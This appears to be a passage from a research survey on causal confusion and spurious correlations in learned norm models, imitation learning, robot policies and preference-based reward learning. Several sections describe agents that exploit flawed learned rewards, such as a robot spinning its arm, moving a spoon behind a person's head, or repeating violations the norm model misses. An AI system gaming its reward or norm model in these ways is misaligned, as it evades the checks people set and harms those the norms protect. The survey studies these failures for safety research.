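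An agent that acts on such a classifier's output can compound the classifier's error. Ovinnikov and Buhmann imagine a camera operator whose reward comes from a classifier that tells cows from camels by the scenery. The operator may end up filming parts of the scene that contain no animal.

### A blue rug and a vase

In an invented example, a norm model is trained on 1,000 steps. In 500 of them the agent steps on a vase, which is a violation, and the other 500 are harmless. Most of the vases in the training rooms stand on a blue rug, so the presence of the rug matches the label in 98% of steps. The model's image recogniser correctly reports whether there is a vase underfoot in only 95% of steps.

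Suppose the model treats the rug and the vase reading as independent pieces of evidence. The weight of each is its log-odds, which the model adds when the evidence points to a violation and subtracts when it points the other way:

- rug: log(0.98 / 0.02) = 3.89
- vase reading: log(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94

A vase seen off the rug scores 2.94 − 3.89 = −0.95, which corresponds to a violation probability of 1 / (1 + e^0.95), or about 0.28. The other combinations follow in the same way, and the expected counts in the training data agree with them:

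| What the model reads | Violations | Harmless steps | Predicted probability of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase, on the rug | 465.5 | 0.5 | 0.999 |
| No vase, on the rug | 24.5 | 9.5 | 0.72 |
| Vase, off the rug | 9.5 | 24.5 | 0.28 |
| No vase, off the rug | 0.5 | 465.5 | 0.001 |

The model has made no statistical mistake here. Of the 34 training steps in which it detected a vase off the rug, only 9.5 were violations, and the rest were errors by the recogniser. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a spurious feature as one that adds information about the label beyond what the core feature provides in training, but adds none in deployment. The rug fits this definition, and it is informative only because the model detects the vase imperfectly.

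With a cut-off at 0.5, the verdict follows the rug in all four rows. The model is right 98% of the time on data like its training set, compared with the 95% it would get from the vase reading alone. If the owner rearranges the furniture so that half of all steps are on a rug, whether or not there is a vase underfoot, the model is right only 50% of the time, while the vase reading is still right 95% of the time. Counterfactual augmentation aims to reduce the rug's weight of 3.89 by adding vases off rugs and rugs without vases to the training data.

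An agent that optimises against this model does worse than the 50% suggests. Let a delivery earn 1 and let λ, the weight on predicted violations, also be 1. The agent has three routes:

- a short route over a vase on the bare floor, with a net reward of 1 − 0.28 = 0.72
- an equally short route over an empty rug, with a net reward of 1 − 0.72 = 0.28
- a long, clear route that loses 0.4 through delay, with a net reward of about 0.60

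The agent breaks the vase. If the model used only the vase reading, the vase route would be worth 0.05 and the rug route 0.95, and the agent would walk across the rug. Raising λ to 2 makes the long route best, so the agent leaves the vase intact but still avoids a harmless rug.

Searching for low-penalty routes also makes the agent run into the model's errors more often. Suppose four equally short routes each cross a vase, each vase independently has a 50% chance of being off the rug, and the recogniser classifies all of them correctly. An agent that picked a route at random would meet a vase below the cut-off half the time. At λ = 1, an agent that picks the route with the lowest penalty steps on such a vase unless all four are on rugs, which means it does so in 15 out of 16 cases (94%).

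### When the correlate wins

A spurious correlate outweighs the cause when it is more reliable in the training data than the model's reading of the cause, or when it is easier to perceive. The rug outweighed the vase reading because it was more reliable, at 98% against 95%. If the recogniser were right 99% of the time, the vase reading would have a weight of 4.60, and a vase off the rug would get a probability of 0.67. Better perception of the cause can therefore reduce the model's dependence on the rug without any change to the rugs.

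Neural networks are also biased towards features that are easy to extract. Hermann and colleagues call a feature's reliability its predictivity and its ease of extraction its availability. In their synthetic data, networks preferred the more available of two equally predictive features. They also preferred a less predictive feature if its advantage in availability was large enough. For example, they preferred a feature that was right 85% of the time and amplified 64-fold to one that was right 90% of the time. Deeper networks were more biased, and linear models showed almost no bias.

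Their theory quantifies the trade-off in a wide network with one hidden layer of rectified linear units, a standard nonlinear component. The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product a · μ, where a is the feature's scale in the input and μ grows with its predictivity. A cause with 95% predictivity has a μ of 1.64 and a correlate with 85% has a μ of 1.04, so the correlate dominates once its scale is about 1.6 times the cause's. The derivation relies on several approximations, so the general pattern matters more than the exact figure.

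The two advantages can also reinforce each other. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability rises with its correlation with the true label. It also found that its measure could miss one shortcut when a network had learned another faster.

*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) tested how far adding training data helps. Each feature was a parity, meaning that it depends on whether a hidden subset of input bits contains an odd number of ones. Parities over more bits are harder to learn, so the number of bits controls a feature's availability. With 8,000 training examples, both a simple network and a transformer could reliably learn a perfectly predictive 16-bit feature on its own. When Paren added five easy features that were right only 60% of the time, both networks struggled to use a perfect feature of 10 bits or more, except when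 the easy features were only two bits long. The networks also trained for longer in the second experiment, so the comparison is rough.

In a separate test with two features, both kinds of network used the better one in every case once they had at least 80,000 examples, provided that the transformer's training time grew with the data. That is encouraging, but the fixed feature in that test was wrong in 15% of examples, so a training set of 80,000 included about 12,000 in which it was wrong. The rug example has 20 such cases in 1,000 steps, and it would have none if all the vases had stood on rugs, however many steps the designers recorded.

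## What does causal confusion in imitation learning explain?

The blue rug is in the room whatever the agent does, but other correlates exist only because the demonstrator acted. When an agent relies on one of these, its own actions determine whether the cue appears. The main study of this problem, *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), concerns agents that copy an expert's actions directly, without a reward or norm model.

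### The brake light

Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, treats copying as supervised learning. A network π trains on pairs of an observation s and the expert's action a, and learns to predict a from s, for example by minimising the average of (a − π(s))². This objective does not take into account why the expert acted.

De Haan and colleagues illustrate the risk with two identical networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. Network A receives an image of the windscreen and the dashboard, and network B receives the same image with the dashboard masked out. Both fit the recordings well, but only B drives well on the road. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes, and A has learned to brake when the light is on. This works almost perfectly in the recordings, because a driver who is braking now was usually braking a moment ago. But the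 light comes on only after braking starts, so A cannot use it to decide when to start braking.

The symptom of causal confusion is that extra information makes a policy worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* tests for this by giving cloned policies the expert's previous action as an additional input in five tasks: a car climbing a hill (MountainCar), a simulated one-legged robot (Hopper), and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the games, the previous action appeared on the screen as a symbol. All the policies had almost no error on held-out expert data, but those with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to earn the same reward as those without it, or never caught up. In Pong, the policy with the extra input had lower held-out loss but played worse.

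"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" also cites earlier results from Wang and others on driving in Grand Theft Auto V. A policy that received the car's recent path predicted held-out driving better than one that did not (perplexity 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). When it drove the car, however, it covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had more collisions (6.5 against 3.4), although collision counts varied widely between runs.

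### Why the errors compound

A policy's mistake changes what it observes next, whereas a photo classifier's mistake has no effect on the next photo. If a policy errs on 0.1% of the states the expert visits and recovers from every mistake, it makes an average of 0.1 mistakes in a 100-step run. But if its first mistake takes it to states the expert never visited, and it is wrong from then on, a mistake at step 1 leads to 100 wrong steps, one at step 2 leads to 99, and so on. The expected total is about 0.001 × (100 + 99 + … + 1), or 5, which is fifty times as many.

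For a learner with error rate ε over a run of length T, the worst-case total error grows with T²ε instead of Tε. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) explain this result, from earlier work by Ross and others, in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*. That earlier work also showed that the DAgger algorithm reduces the growth to Tε by repeatedly asking the expert what to do in the states the learner actually reaches.

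Relying on the brake light makes this worse, because the policy's own actions control that input directly. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, argue that many reported cases of causal confusion have this form, which they call the copycat problem. When a car waits at a red light and then drives off, a policy that repeats the previous action is wrong at only one step, but that is the step when the car must start moving.

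They cloned experts on six simulated robots. Each clone saw two consecutive frames, from which it could recover the previous action. A separate network tried to predict each next action from the nine before it. On all six robots, the clone's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. For Hopper, the squared error was 0.0086 for the expert and 0.0011 for the clone. Clones whose actions were more predictable relative to their expert's tended to earn less reward. On one running robot, some clones never started to move.

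### Mask and intervene

To address causal confusion, de Haan and colleagues train a policy for each possible set of relevant inputs, then try policies out to find the right set.

1. Split the observation into n separate factors. In the simple control tasks, these are the given variables. For the Atari games, a network first compresses each pair of frames into 30 or 50 numbers.
2. Represent each hypothesis as a mask G, a list of n ones and zeros in which a one marks a factor as a cause of the expert's action. There are 2ⁿ masks.
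3. Train one network f for all of them. Its input is [X ⊙ G, G], the observation with the masked factors set to zero, followed by the mask itself. Training draws masks at random.
4. Search for the best mask. In policy execution mode, draw a mask, run its policy for an episode, and record the total reward. Fit a linear regression from the masks to the rewards, which gives each factor a weight, and draw the next masks with probability proportional to exp(w · G). After enough episodes, keep the most probable mask.

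When an expert is available, step 4 can query the expert instead. The algorithm collects states by running a mixture of the masked policies, picks the states where the policies disagree most, asks the expert what to do there, and favours the masks whose policies match the answers.

The regression keeps the search manageable because thirty factors allow over a billion masks but need only thirty weights. However, it assumes that each factor contributes separately.

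Recordings alone can't settle which variables cause the expert's actions, as De Haan and colleagues found on MountainCar. The irrelevant previous action shared 0.654 bits of information with the expert's current action, while the two real causes shared 0.377 and 0.707, so correlation does not single out the previous action as irrelevant. Controlling for the previous state and action did not help. All three values fell below 0.03, because in a deterministic simulator the previous state and action already fix the current state.

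On MountainCar and Hopper, policy execution found the correct mask and came close to the reward of a policy without the misleading input within tens of episodes. GAIL, the adversarial method that Żołna and colleagues built on, did as well on Hopper after about 1,500 episodes. Dropout, a third baseline that hides random inputs during training but not afterwards, helped less. Querying the expert closed only part of the gap, but it took far fewer queries than DAgger, which needed hundreds on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper.

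In the Atari games, expert queries did not work, but policy execution matched the unconfounded baseline in Pong and UpNDown and improved on the confounded policy in Enduro. The method also needs properly separated factors. Rotating the MountainCar state so that each coordinate mixed causes with the correlate lowered the reward after 20 expert queries from −140 to −165.

These are good results on a fairly easy version of the problem. The researchers planted the correlate themselves, as a single input that a mask could remove, and they say realistic settings still need to be tried.

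### Is the problem causal?

Spencer and colleagues dispute the diagnosis. In statistics, a confounder is a hidden variable that influences both the input and the outcome, but in de Haan and colleagues' experiments the learner observes everything that influenced the expert. Plain cloning would learn to act as the expert does if it had unlimited data covering every situation and a network flexible enough to represent the expert. Spencer and colleagues therefore attribute the failures to limited data or limited models, combined with inputs that shift once the policy is in control. They found that plain cloning did very well on common imitation learning benchmarks, and concluded that those benchmarks are too easy.

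I think the two accounts agree on how the failing policy behaves but differ on how to fix it. Spencer and colleagues argue that broader data can be enough, and so can a simulator that shows which states the learner will visit. By their argument, though, extra recordings with the same rugs would not fix the model in the rug example, because it cannot read every vase correctly.

### Noise that outlasts a single step

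There are also cases with a real confounder. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise*, consider a pilot who demonstrates flying a small drone in a straight line on a windy day. The recorded action is

a_t = π_E(s_t) + u_t + u_{t−1}

where π_E(s_t) is what the pilot intended and each u is a gust that lasts for two steps. The gust u_{t−1} has already pushed the drone to its current position s_t, and it is still affecting the action at time t. Position and action are therefore correlated for a reason that has nothing to do with the pilot's intentions.

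An example with invented numbers shows how large the error can be. Let s be the drone's distance to the right of the line, and let an action a move it by a. The pilot steers back by half the distance, so π_E(s) = −0.5s. If the gusts have a variance of 1, the drone's position has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1 with the gust still blowing. Cloning then learns a slope of −0.5 + 1/4 = −0.25, so the clone corrects half as strongly as the pilot, and its position has a variance of 8 in the same wind. Longer recordings on similar days would give the same wrong slope.

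Swamy and colleagues fix this with instrumental variable regression, a technique from econometrics. They use the previous state s_{t−1} as the instrument because the drone was in that state before the gust u_{t−1} affected it. In the example, s_{t−1} has a covariance of −1.5 with the current action and 3 with the current position, so the estimated slope is −1.5 / 3 = −0.5, which is the pilot's true rule.

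They offer two algorithms for the general case. DoubIL uses a simulator to draw a fresh current state from each previous one, which breaks the link to the gust. ResiduIL needs only the recordings. It trains a second network to predict the learner's remaining error from the previous state, and adjusts the learner until little of that error is predictable. On three simulated control tasks with artificial noise, both came closer to the expert's intended actions than cloning did. With enough data, they nearly matched the expert on two simulated walking robots. The method weakens as the noise lasts longer, because the instrument must come from further back and so predicts the present state less well.

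*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats this as a special case. Its framework also covers hidden factors that the expert does respond to, such as a sound the expert heard but the camera did not record.

### What carries over to norms

An agent can learn a norm by imitating someone who follows it. Suppose an expert steers a delivery robot and stops whenever a person crosses its path. A recording of 1,000 steps contains 20 stops of 10 steps each. A policy that always repeats the previous action is wrong only when a stop begins and when it ends. That is 40 errors, so the policy is 96% accurate, including on new recordings of the same kind. When the policy controls the robot, the robot starts out moving and never stops for anyone.

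The cue can also accompany restraint without being caused by it. If the lights are always off when the expert slows down for sleeping patients, a clone may slow down in every dark room and speed past someone asleep in daylight. Correlated noise can weaken a norm. A demonstrator who is in a hurry all morning ends up closer to the vases and also steers closer to them, so the clone learns to give them less room than the demonstrator intends.

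Other parts of the research carry over less well, because a cloned policy has no separate norm model. It outputs only actions, so when it slows down, no score shows whether it did so because of a norm or because the expert's task required it. Designers also have no λ to raise and no learned constraint to move to another task. They can still repaint a vase and check whether the policy's route changes, but a change does not show which of the expert's reasons the policy has learned.

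The copycat loop is also less of a threat to norm models trained against a practising agent, as in MORAL. De Haan and colleagues found that GAIL's training curves were about the same with and without the previous action in the input. The discriminator's tendency to rely on irrelevant differences is a separate problem, as is the failure of some learned rewards when an agent optimises them.

Using mask-and-intervene for norms would require care in choosing the signal that selects the mask. Policy execution selects the mask that earns the most reward. In Delivery, where the task reward counts only deliveries, a mask that hides the vases could be selected, because an agent that ignores vases takes shorter routes. Asking people suits norms better. One could train a norm classifier with random masks and ask people to judge the cases where the masked versions disagree. De Haan and colleagues did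 not try this, and expert queries were the weaker of their two modes.

### Robot policies trained on mixed datasets

Researchers now apply the same kind of supervised learning to far larger collections of robot recordings. The biggest open one, Open X-Embodiment, holds more than a million episodes from many separately collected datasets. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) investigated why policies trained on it generalise poorly. In one example, three such policies were told to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one of the datasets. All three tried to pick up a coke can, a task found only in another dataset.

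Xing and colleagues used features from pretrained image networks to measure how varied each of 27 component datasets was and how much they overlapped. Each dataset was far less varied than typical image datasets, and the 27 barely overlapped, since each laboratory had its own rooms, cameras and tasks. The camera angle therefore reveals which dataset an image belongs to, which narrows down the task.

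They express the strength of this link with a formula for two equally large datasets that share neither tasks u nor irrelevant conditions v, such as viewpoints. Inside each dataset, u and v are independent. The normalised mutual information between them, which runs from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (each determines the other), is

Ī(u, v) = 4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the entropies, in bits, of u and v within the two datasets. If each dataset has one task and one viewpoint, C is 0 and Ī is 1. With four equally common tasks and four viewpoints in each, every entropy is 2 bits, so C is 8 and Ī falls to 0.33. But the viewpoint still identifies the dataset with certainty in the second case. Variety within each dataset makes the shortcut a smaller part of the picture, and only overlap between the datasets removes it.

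Xing and colleagues tested this in simulation by training policies on two sets of demonstrations, each pairing its own range of viewpoints with its own object positions, and then swapping the pairings. Increasing the variety within each set and reducing the differences between the sets moved policies from relying entirely on the viewpoint to succeeding on some swapped cases. This held across three kinds of model, except that more object positions did not help the model that took no language input. Added variety also hurt performance when it introduced a new correlation. When the researchers raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave every task its own viewpoint, one model's success on the swapped cases fell to zero.

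They repeated the test on a real robot arm with π0, a pretrained robot policy, fine-tuned on two objects, each seen from only one camera position. The shortcut score is a human rating of how far the policy carried out the task associated with the viewpoint instead of the requested task.

| Training data | Shortcut score | Success on swapped pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one viewpoint each | 0.60 | 0.20 |
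| Plus a third object filmed from both viewpoints | 0 | 0.75 |
| Plus synthetic images from the other viewpoint | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The third object gave the two sets something in common, and its demonstrations also taught the policy about the other two objects. This is encouraging for norm data, because filming every object in every room would be too expensive. Mixed collections still carry the risk that Ovinnikov and Buhmann described for pooled demonstrations, except that the sources are whole laboratories. The tests were also small and controlled, and Xing and colleagues do not identify which correlations policies trained on the full collection rely on.

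### Following the scene instead of the instruction

Many of these robot policies are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) removed the instruction. On LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of manipulation tasks, OpenVLA-OFT still completed 69.1% of attempts without it, compared with 97.1% with it, and π0.5 completed 51.7%, compared with 96.9%. Success fell to about 10% for both models only in the group of tasks that share a single scene, where the images do not reveal which task to do.

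They then gave the models new but feasible instructions in the familiar scenes, 50 tasks in all. π0.5 carried out the requested task in 13.2% of attempts and the scene's original training task in 60.9%. Removing the original task's object from one group of scenes raised average success across three models only from 20% to 40%, so part of the failure was ordinary difficulty with unfamiliar tasks.

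If someone gives a norm as an instruction, such as "leave the top shelf alone", a policy like this may carry on with whatever it usually does in that kitchen. This is an inference, since the tests used instructions to do alternative tasks, not instructions to refrain from something.

The training data do not fully determine how strong the shortcut becomes. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, trained several models on the same two simulated tasks, each filmed from its own viewpoint, and then swapped the viewpoints. In 99% of trials, π0 attempted the task it had seen from that viewpoint in training. A smaller model, SmolVLA, never did, but a version of it with an older language-and-vision component did in 45%. Although SmolVLA avoided the shortcut, it completed only 10% of the swapped tasks. In a similar test, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling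 Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, found that their base model completed none of the swapped tasks and had a shortcut score of 0.73. Both groups reduced the effect by changing the models' internal representations during training.

Gerigk and colleagues also tested a real two-armed robot that had to place a cup on the left or the right. In training, the purple cup always went left and the green one right. When they swapped the colours, the version of SmolVLA with the older component followed the colour in 17.5% of trials. The same version, trained with a blue towel also in the background whenever the cup was purple, followed the visual cues in every swapped trial. On the trained pairings, the first model succeeded in 95% of trials and the second in 100%, so a test without swaps would have favoured the model that relied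 more on the cues. They trained only one model per condition, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

At run time, Fang and colleagues compute the action with and without the instruction and exaggerate the difference, which strengthens the influence of language. In the better of two versions, this raised π0.5's success on the new instructions from 13.2% to 21.7%. But the instruction can itself act as a shortcut. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes policies in which a familiar instruction triggers a memorised trajectory or location, and the camera image only adjusts the details. It notes that exaggerating the effect of the whole instruction strengthens this shortcut as well as the policy's use of the instruction to find the object in the image.

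## Why can a norm model pass its tests and fail once an agent optimises it?

An experimenter can expose a cloned policy's reliance on the wrong cue by swapping the cameras or the cups. With a learned reward, the problem can appear without any swap. An agent trained on the reward searches for whatever earns the highest score, and this search can take it to situations where the cue and the cause no longer occur together.

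Designers usually check a learned reward or norm model on held-out data, meaning examples from the same collection that they kept out of training. If nearly all the blue objects in the collection were vases, the same is true of the held-out part, so a model that judges by colour passes. An agent that optimises the model's score then reaches high-scoring states more often, whether they score highly because the behaviour is good or because the model overrates it. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) named this failure reward misidentification and studied it in simulated robots in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*.

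### Robots that learned from comparisons

The rewards in their experiments are task rewards, which measure how well a robot does its job, not norm models. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must bring its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a robot must bring a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it must scratch a spot on a person's arm. Feeding comes closest to involving a norm, because its true reward also accounts for force on the person and food that lands on them.

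A network learned each reward from comparisons, with the same kind of preference model that MORAL uses for its questions. The model turns the total rewards of two trajectories into the probability that a person prefers one of them. Totals of 2 and 1, for example, give a probability of 0.73 for the better trajectory. Training looks for the network parameters θ that make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, which means maximising

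L(θ) = ∏ exp(r_θ(τ_j)) / (exp(r_θ(τ_i)) + exp(r_θ(τ_j)))

over all pairs in which the label favours τ_j over τ_i. The likelihood depends only on differences between the trajectories in the data, so it barely restricts the reward anywhere else.

Tien and colleagues replaced the human labeller with a known true reward, so that they could measure the outcome:

1. Train an expert policy on the true reward.
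2. Record trajectories in which random actions replace a share of the expert's actions, from none to all.
3. Label every pair of trajectories according to the true reward. With 324 trajectories, this gives 52,326 pairs.
4. Train a network on these labels and test it on 1,770 pairs from 60 other trajectories.
5. Train a new policy for a million steps on the learned reward alone, and score it on the true task.

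| | Reacher | Feeding | Itch Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy of the learned reward | 0.966 | 0.976 | 0.928 |
| Success of the agent trained on the learned reward | 0.100 | 0.603 | 0.013 |
| Success of the agent trained on the true reward | 0.827 | 0.990 | 0.970 |
| Learned reward earned by the first agent | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Learned reward earned by the second agent | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |

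The last two rows rule out the simplest explanation, that the learned reward was fine and the first agent just trained badly. If that were true, the learned reward would have been higher for the agent that did the task well.

In Reacher, the agent folded up the arm and spun it. The arm's rotation speed correlated slightly with the true reward in the training data, so the learned reward rose slightly with speed. The agent spun the arm far faster than usual, so even this slight effect produced a large total reward. On recorded behaviour, the same model correctly scored a folded arm below one that reached the target.

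The feeding robot moved the spoon past the person's mouth and behind their head. In nearly all the recordings the spoon approached from the front, and the model learned to reward the signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of the distance. In a simplified version, let d be the spoon's position in centimetres, negative in front of the mouth and positive behind it. The true reward is −|d| and the learned reward is d. These are equal until the spoon passes the mouth, so no comparison between trajectories that stay in front can distinguish them. At 30 cm in front, both are −30, but at 20 cm behind, the true reward is −20 and the learned one is +20.

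The test was also fairly easy. If the six levels of random action were equally common, about 84% of the training pairs came from different levels, and a model can rank most of those using any feature that gets worse as actions become more random. Adding more pairs of the same kind, from 780 to 52,326, raised success from 0.057 to 0.603 in Feeding, but only from 0.040 to 0.100 in Reacher and from 0 to 0.013 in Itch Scratching.

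A simulated running robot was an exception. With the two larger datasets, the expert scored about as high as the new agent, or higher, on the learned reward. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the true reward depending on essentially one feature, forward speed, which the model received directly as an input.

### What made the failure worse

To measure distribution shift, they trained a classifier to distinguish the states and actions in the reward's training data from those of the new agent. They used its output to estimate the Kullback–Leibler divergence in both directions and added the two estimates. The sum is 0 if the two sets have the same distribution, and it grows as the distributions become more different.

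| Condition | Task | Shift with the condition | Shift without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant inputs | Itch Scratching | 18.7 | 8.6 |
| Irrelevant inputs | Feeding | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Noisy preferences | Feeding | 13.2 | 4.7 |
| Food hidden from the reward model | Feeding | 45.7 | 4.7 |
| No direct input for a successful scratch | Itch Scratching | 15.6 | 8.6 |

Irrelevant inputs, or distractors, did the clearest damage in Reacher, where performance fell almost in proportion to their number. Removing them did not help in Feeding, because the model misused a causal feature, the spoon's position relative to the mouth. A norm model could fail in the same way even after its designers had removed every colour and background from its inputs.

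The noise experiments used several kinds of imperfect labeller. One chose at random according to the preference formula, one gave less weight to earlier steps, one skipped pairs in which both trajectories were poor, and one gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. Test accuracy stayed high while the agents' performance dropped sharply. Even the first labeller, which got fewer than 3% of pairs wrong, did harm. Models with a validation accuracy of 0.995 led to worse behaviour than models trained on less data that scored 0.985. In Feeding, the reward learned from noisy labels matched the true reward more closely on the training data than the reward learned from clean labels did, but less closely on the states the agents visited.

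Larger networks did not reliably help either. Only Feeding with the largest dataset improved steadily with network size. In three of four comparisons between a smaller and a larger network, the larger one had the greater measured shift.

Hiding a cause, the food, from the reward model had the largest effect in the table. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and its success rate was 0.040. An agent trained on the true reward reached 0.990 without seeing the food, so the task was still possible. The comparison model that did see the food reached 0.973, against 0.603 in the main experiment. This suggests that results in Feeding depend heavily on the exact set-up.

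A reward model can fail to learn a rule even when it receives all the information it needs, as happened in Itch Scratching. In that task, a scratch counts only if the tool touches the right spot, has moved far enough since the last contact and does not press too hard. The reward model did not learn this rule until the researchers added an input that marked successful scratches. In many norms, too, a feature matters only in combination with others.

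Tien and colleagues also tried two repairs. The first, penalising the agent for leaving the training distribution, made its behaviour worse because the agent found ways to exploit the penalty too. In the second, they collected new trajectories from the latest policy, labelled them correctly, retrained, and repeated this 50 times. Test error stayed very low, but the agent still performed poorly. Although preliminary, this second result suggests that fresh labels may not be enough.

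### Choosing which comparisons to ask for

A set of recorded trajectories may contain a few that separate the true goal from the spurious one, but random sampling may rarely select them. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) studied this problem in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, using six small gridworld tasks called Confusing Minigrid. "Offline" means that the reward model learns only from trajectories already recorded.

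In three tasks, the agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. In recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops, calm water coincides with success, but an agent rewarded for calm water can earn the reward by stopping anywhere. In the other three tasks, the goal has its usual position or colour in 90% of training cases, but that feature varies freely at test time. Low-scoring trajectories make up at most 10% of each dataset, to imitate settings where failures are too costly to record often.

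Their method, IMPEC, spends some of the labelling budget on building a ranking:

1. Train a Bayesian neural network on randomly chosen comparisons. It keeps a probability distribution over its weights θ, which gives a measure of how uncertain the learned reward is.
2. For each unranked trajectory ξ, estimate the information gain H(θ | T, ξ) − H(θ | ψ, T, ξ). Here H is uncertainty, T is the ranking so far and ψ is the place of ξ in it. Pick the trajectory with the largest gain.
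3. Ask a person to compare it with trajectories already in the ranking until its place is clear. The network's own estimate of its reward narrows the search.
4. Derive its relation to every other ranked trajectory and add all these pairs to the training data.

The ranking holds at most 30 trajectories. With binary search, about five answers can place a new trajectory in a nearly full ranking, which produces almost 30 labelled pairs.

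IMPEC and the methods it was compared with each had 300 answers in four of the tasks and 600 in the other two. IMPEC's average return was 17.65 in the version with lava, against 8.70 for random comparisons, and 18.13 against 12.90 in the simplest water task. IMPEC made little difference when the agent had to fetch a key of varying colour (11.52 against 10.60), and every method failed at finding the right door. Each result comes from five runs, and the averages mostly reflect how many of the five learned the spurious goal. Chen and colleagues describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong.

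In a separate test with 25 runs per method, IMPEC again failed less often than the baseline, in 2 runs compared with 6 (p = 0.082). Information gain without the ranking also failed in 6, so choosing uncertain comparisons was not enough by itself. The baseline became as consistent as IMPEC with 1,500 labelled pairs instead of 150, but still failed in some runs with 900. More data probably worked here because the recordings contained some trajectories that break the correlation, and a larger sample of pairs included enough of them.

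### Later tests

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, trained reward models on tasks where a robot had to handle the larger of two cubes, which always had the same colour within each task's training data. For picking up the cube, a standard preference model ranked 98.0% of held-out pairs correctly, but only 54.0% after the colours were swapped. A version that used camera images fell from 83.3% to 16.7%, well below chance, so it was mostly choosing by colour. Raising the number of comparisons from 200 to 2,000 per task barely improved the standard method, since every added pair had the same correlation. The result confirms that held-out tests can miss this kind of flaw, but it does not show that an agent would find it, because the researchers swapped the colours themselves.

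Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, tested the role of optimisation. Their robots' planner samples many action sequences and favours those with the highest learned reward. Across four simulated tasks, searching harder cut the true return by up to 76%, while accuracy on held-out labels stayed between 0.75 and 0.97. With human labels, the planner opened a drawer in 0 of 20 runs, but the cloned policy it started from, which did no search, succeeded in 10 of 10. This is strong evidence that optimisation causes the failure, because the reward model stays the same and only the amount of search changes.

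Some robot reward models already fail on recorded behaviour. *Position* (2026) tested three of them on a video of a robot spilling nuts outside a plate, and the predicted reward kept rising through the failure. Their accuracy at ordering pairs was 0.72 to 0.77 on simple pick-and-place tasks and approached chance on harder ones. The paper attributes this to a shortage of examples of bad behaviour. Norm data has the same shortage because most recordings show people complying.

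### From a task reward to a norm penalty

An agent with a norm model maximises r − λĉ, the task reward minus the weighted predicted violation. It can therefore increase its objective by lowering ĉ as well as by raising r, which steers it towards violations the model misses, as in the example of the vase and the rug. It also avoids acceptable actions that the model wrongly flags, so it stops producing the experience that would reveal those errors.

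The attraction may be weaker for a penalty, though. In Reacher, the learned reward kept rising as the arm spun faster. When a predicted violation cannot fall below zero, most ordinary behaviour already scores zero, so the penalty alone gives an agent no reason to seek out strange states. A score with no lower limit lacks this protection. For example, the cost model that Dai and colleagues trained for language models gives harmless responses negative scores, so a language model can keep lowering its cost after its responses are already harmless.

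The task reward usually provides the missing incentive, because norms tend to matter most where breaking them increases that reward. Suppose a norm model misses 2% of violations in held-out data, and an agent tries 50 different reward-increasing violations in training. If each has an independent 2% chance of going unpenalised, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. When λ is large enough to deter the rest, the agent learns to repeat the unpenalised one. The model then misses nearly every violation the agent commits, although its miss rate on the test data is still 2%.

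*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports a related selection effect. An agent that picks the action with the lowest estimated future cost tends to pick one whose cost is underestimated, even if the errors average zero. Two standard algorithms consistently estimated future costs below the true values measured over 1,000 episodes. The cost of each step was known in those experiments, so the errors came from estimating totals, not from learning the wrong norm.

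Monitoring real violations would reveal the problem but might not fix it. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) gives an example with two actions. The safe one has reward 0 and cost 0, and the unsafe one has reward 1 and cost 1, but the learned cost is 0 for both. If λ rises whenever a real violation occurs, it rises forever and the agent still chooses the unsafe action, so the norm model itself has to change.

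Some methods update the norm model during training. In inverse constrained reinforcement learning, each new policy produces new behaviour that the constraint can learn to penalise, so a violation that the model misses and the agent exploits in one round can become a training example in the next. This protection ends when the designers freeze the model and train another agent on it. It also requires the model to distinguish the violation from acceptable behaviour, which the scratching example shows it may fail to do even with all the relevant inputs.

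*Trial without Error* (2017) warns that a game-playing agent might stumble on ways of dying that a learned safety blocker does not recognise. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) warns that a robot might similarly exploit a learned success classifier, and says that how much it can do so depends strongly on the classifier's negative examples.

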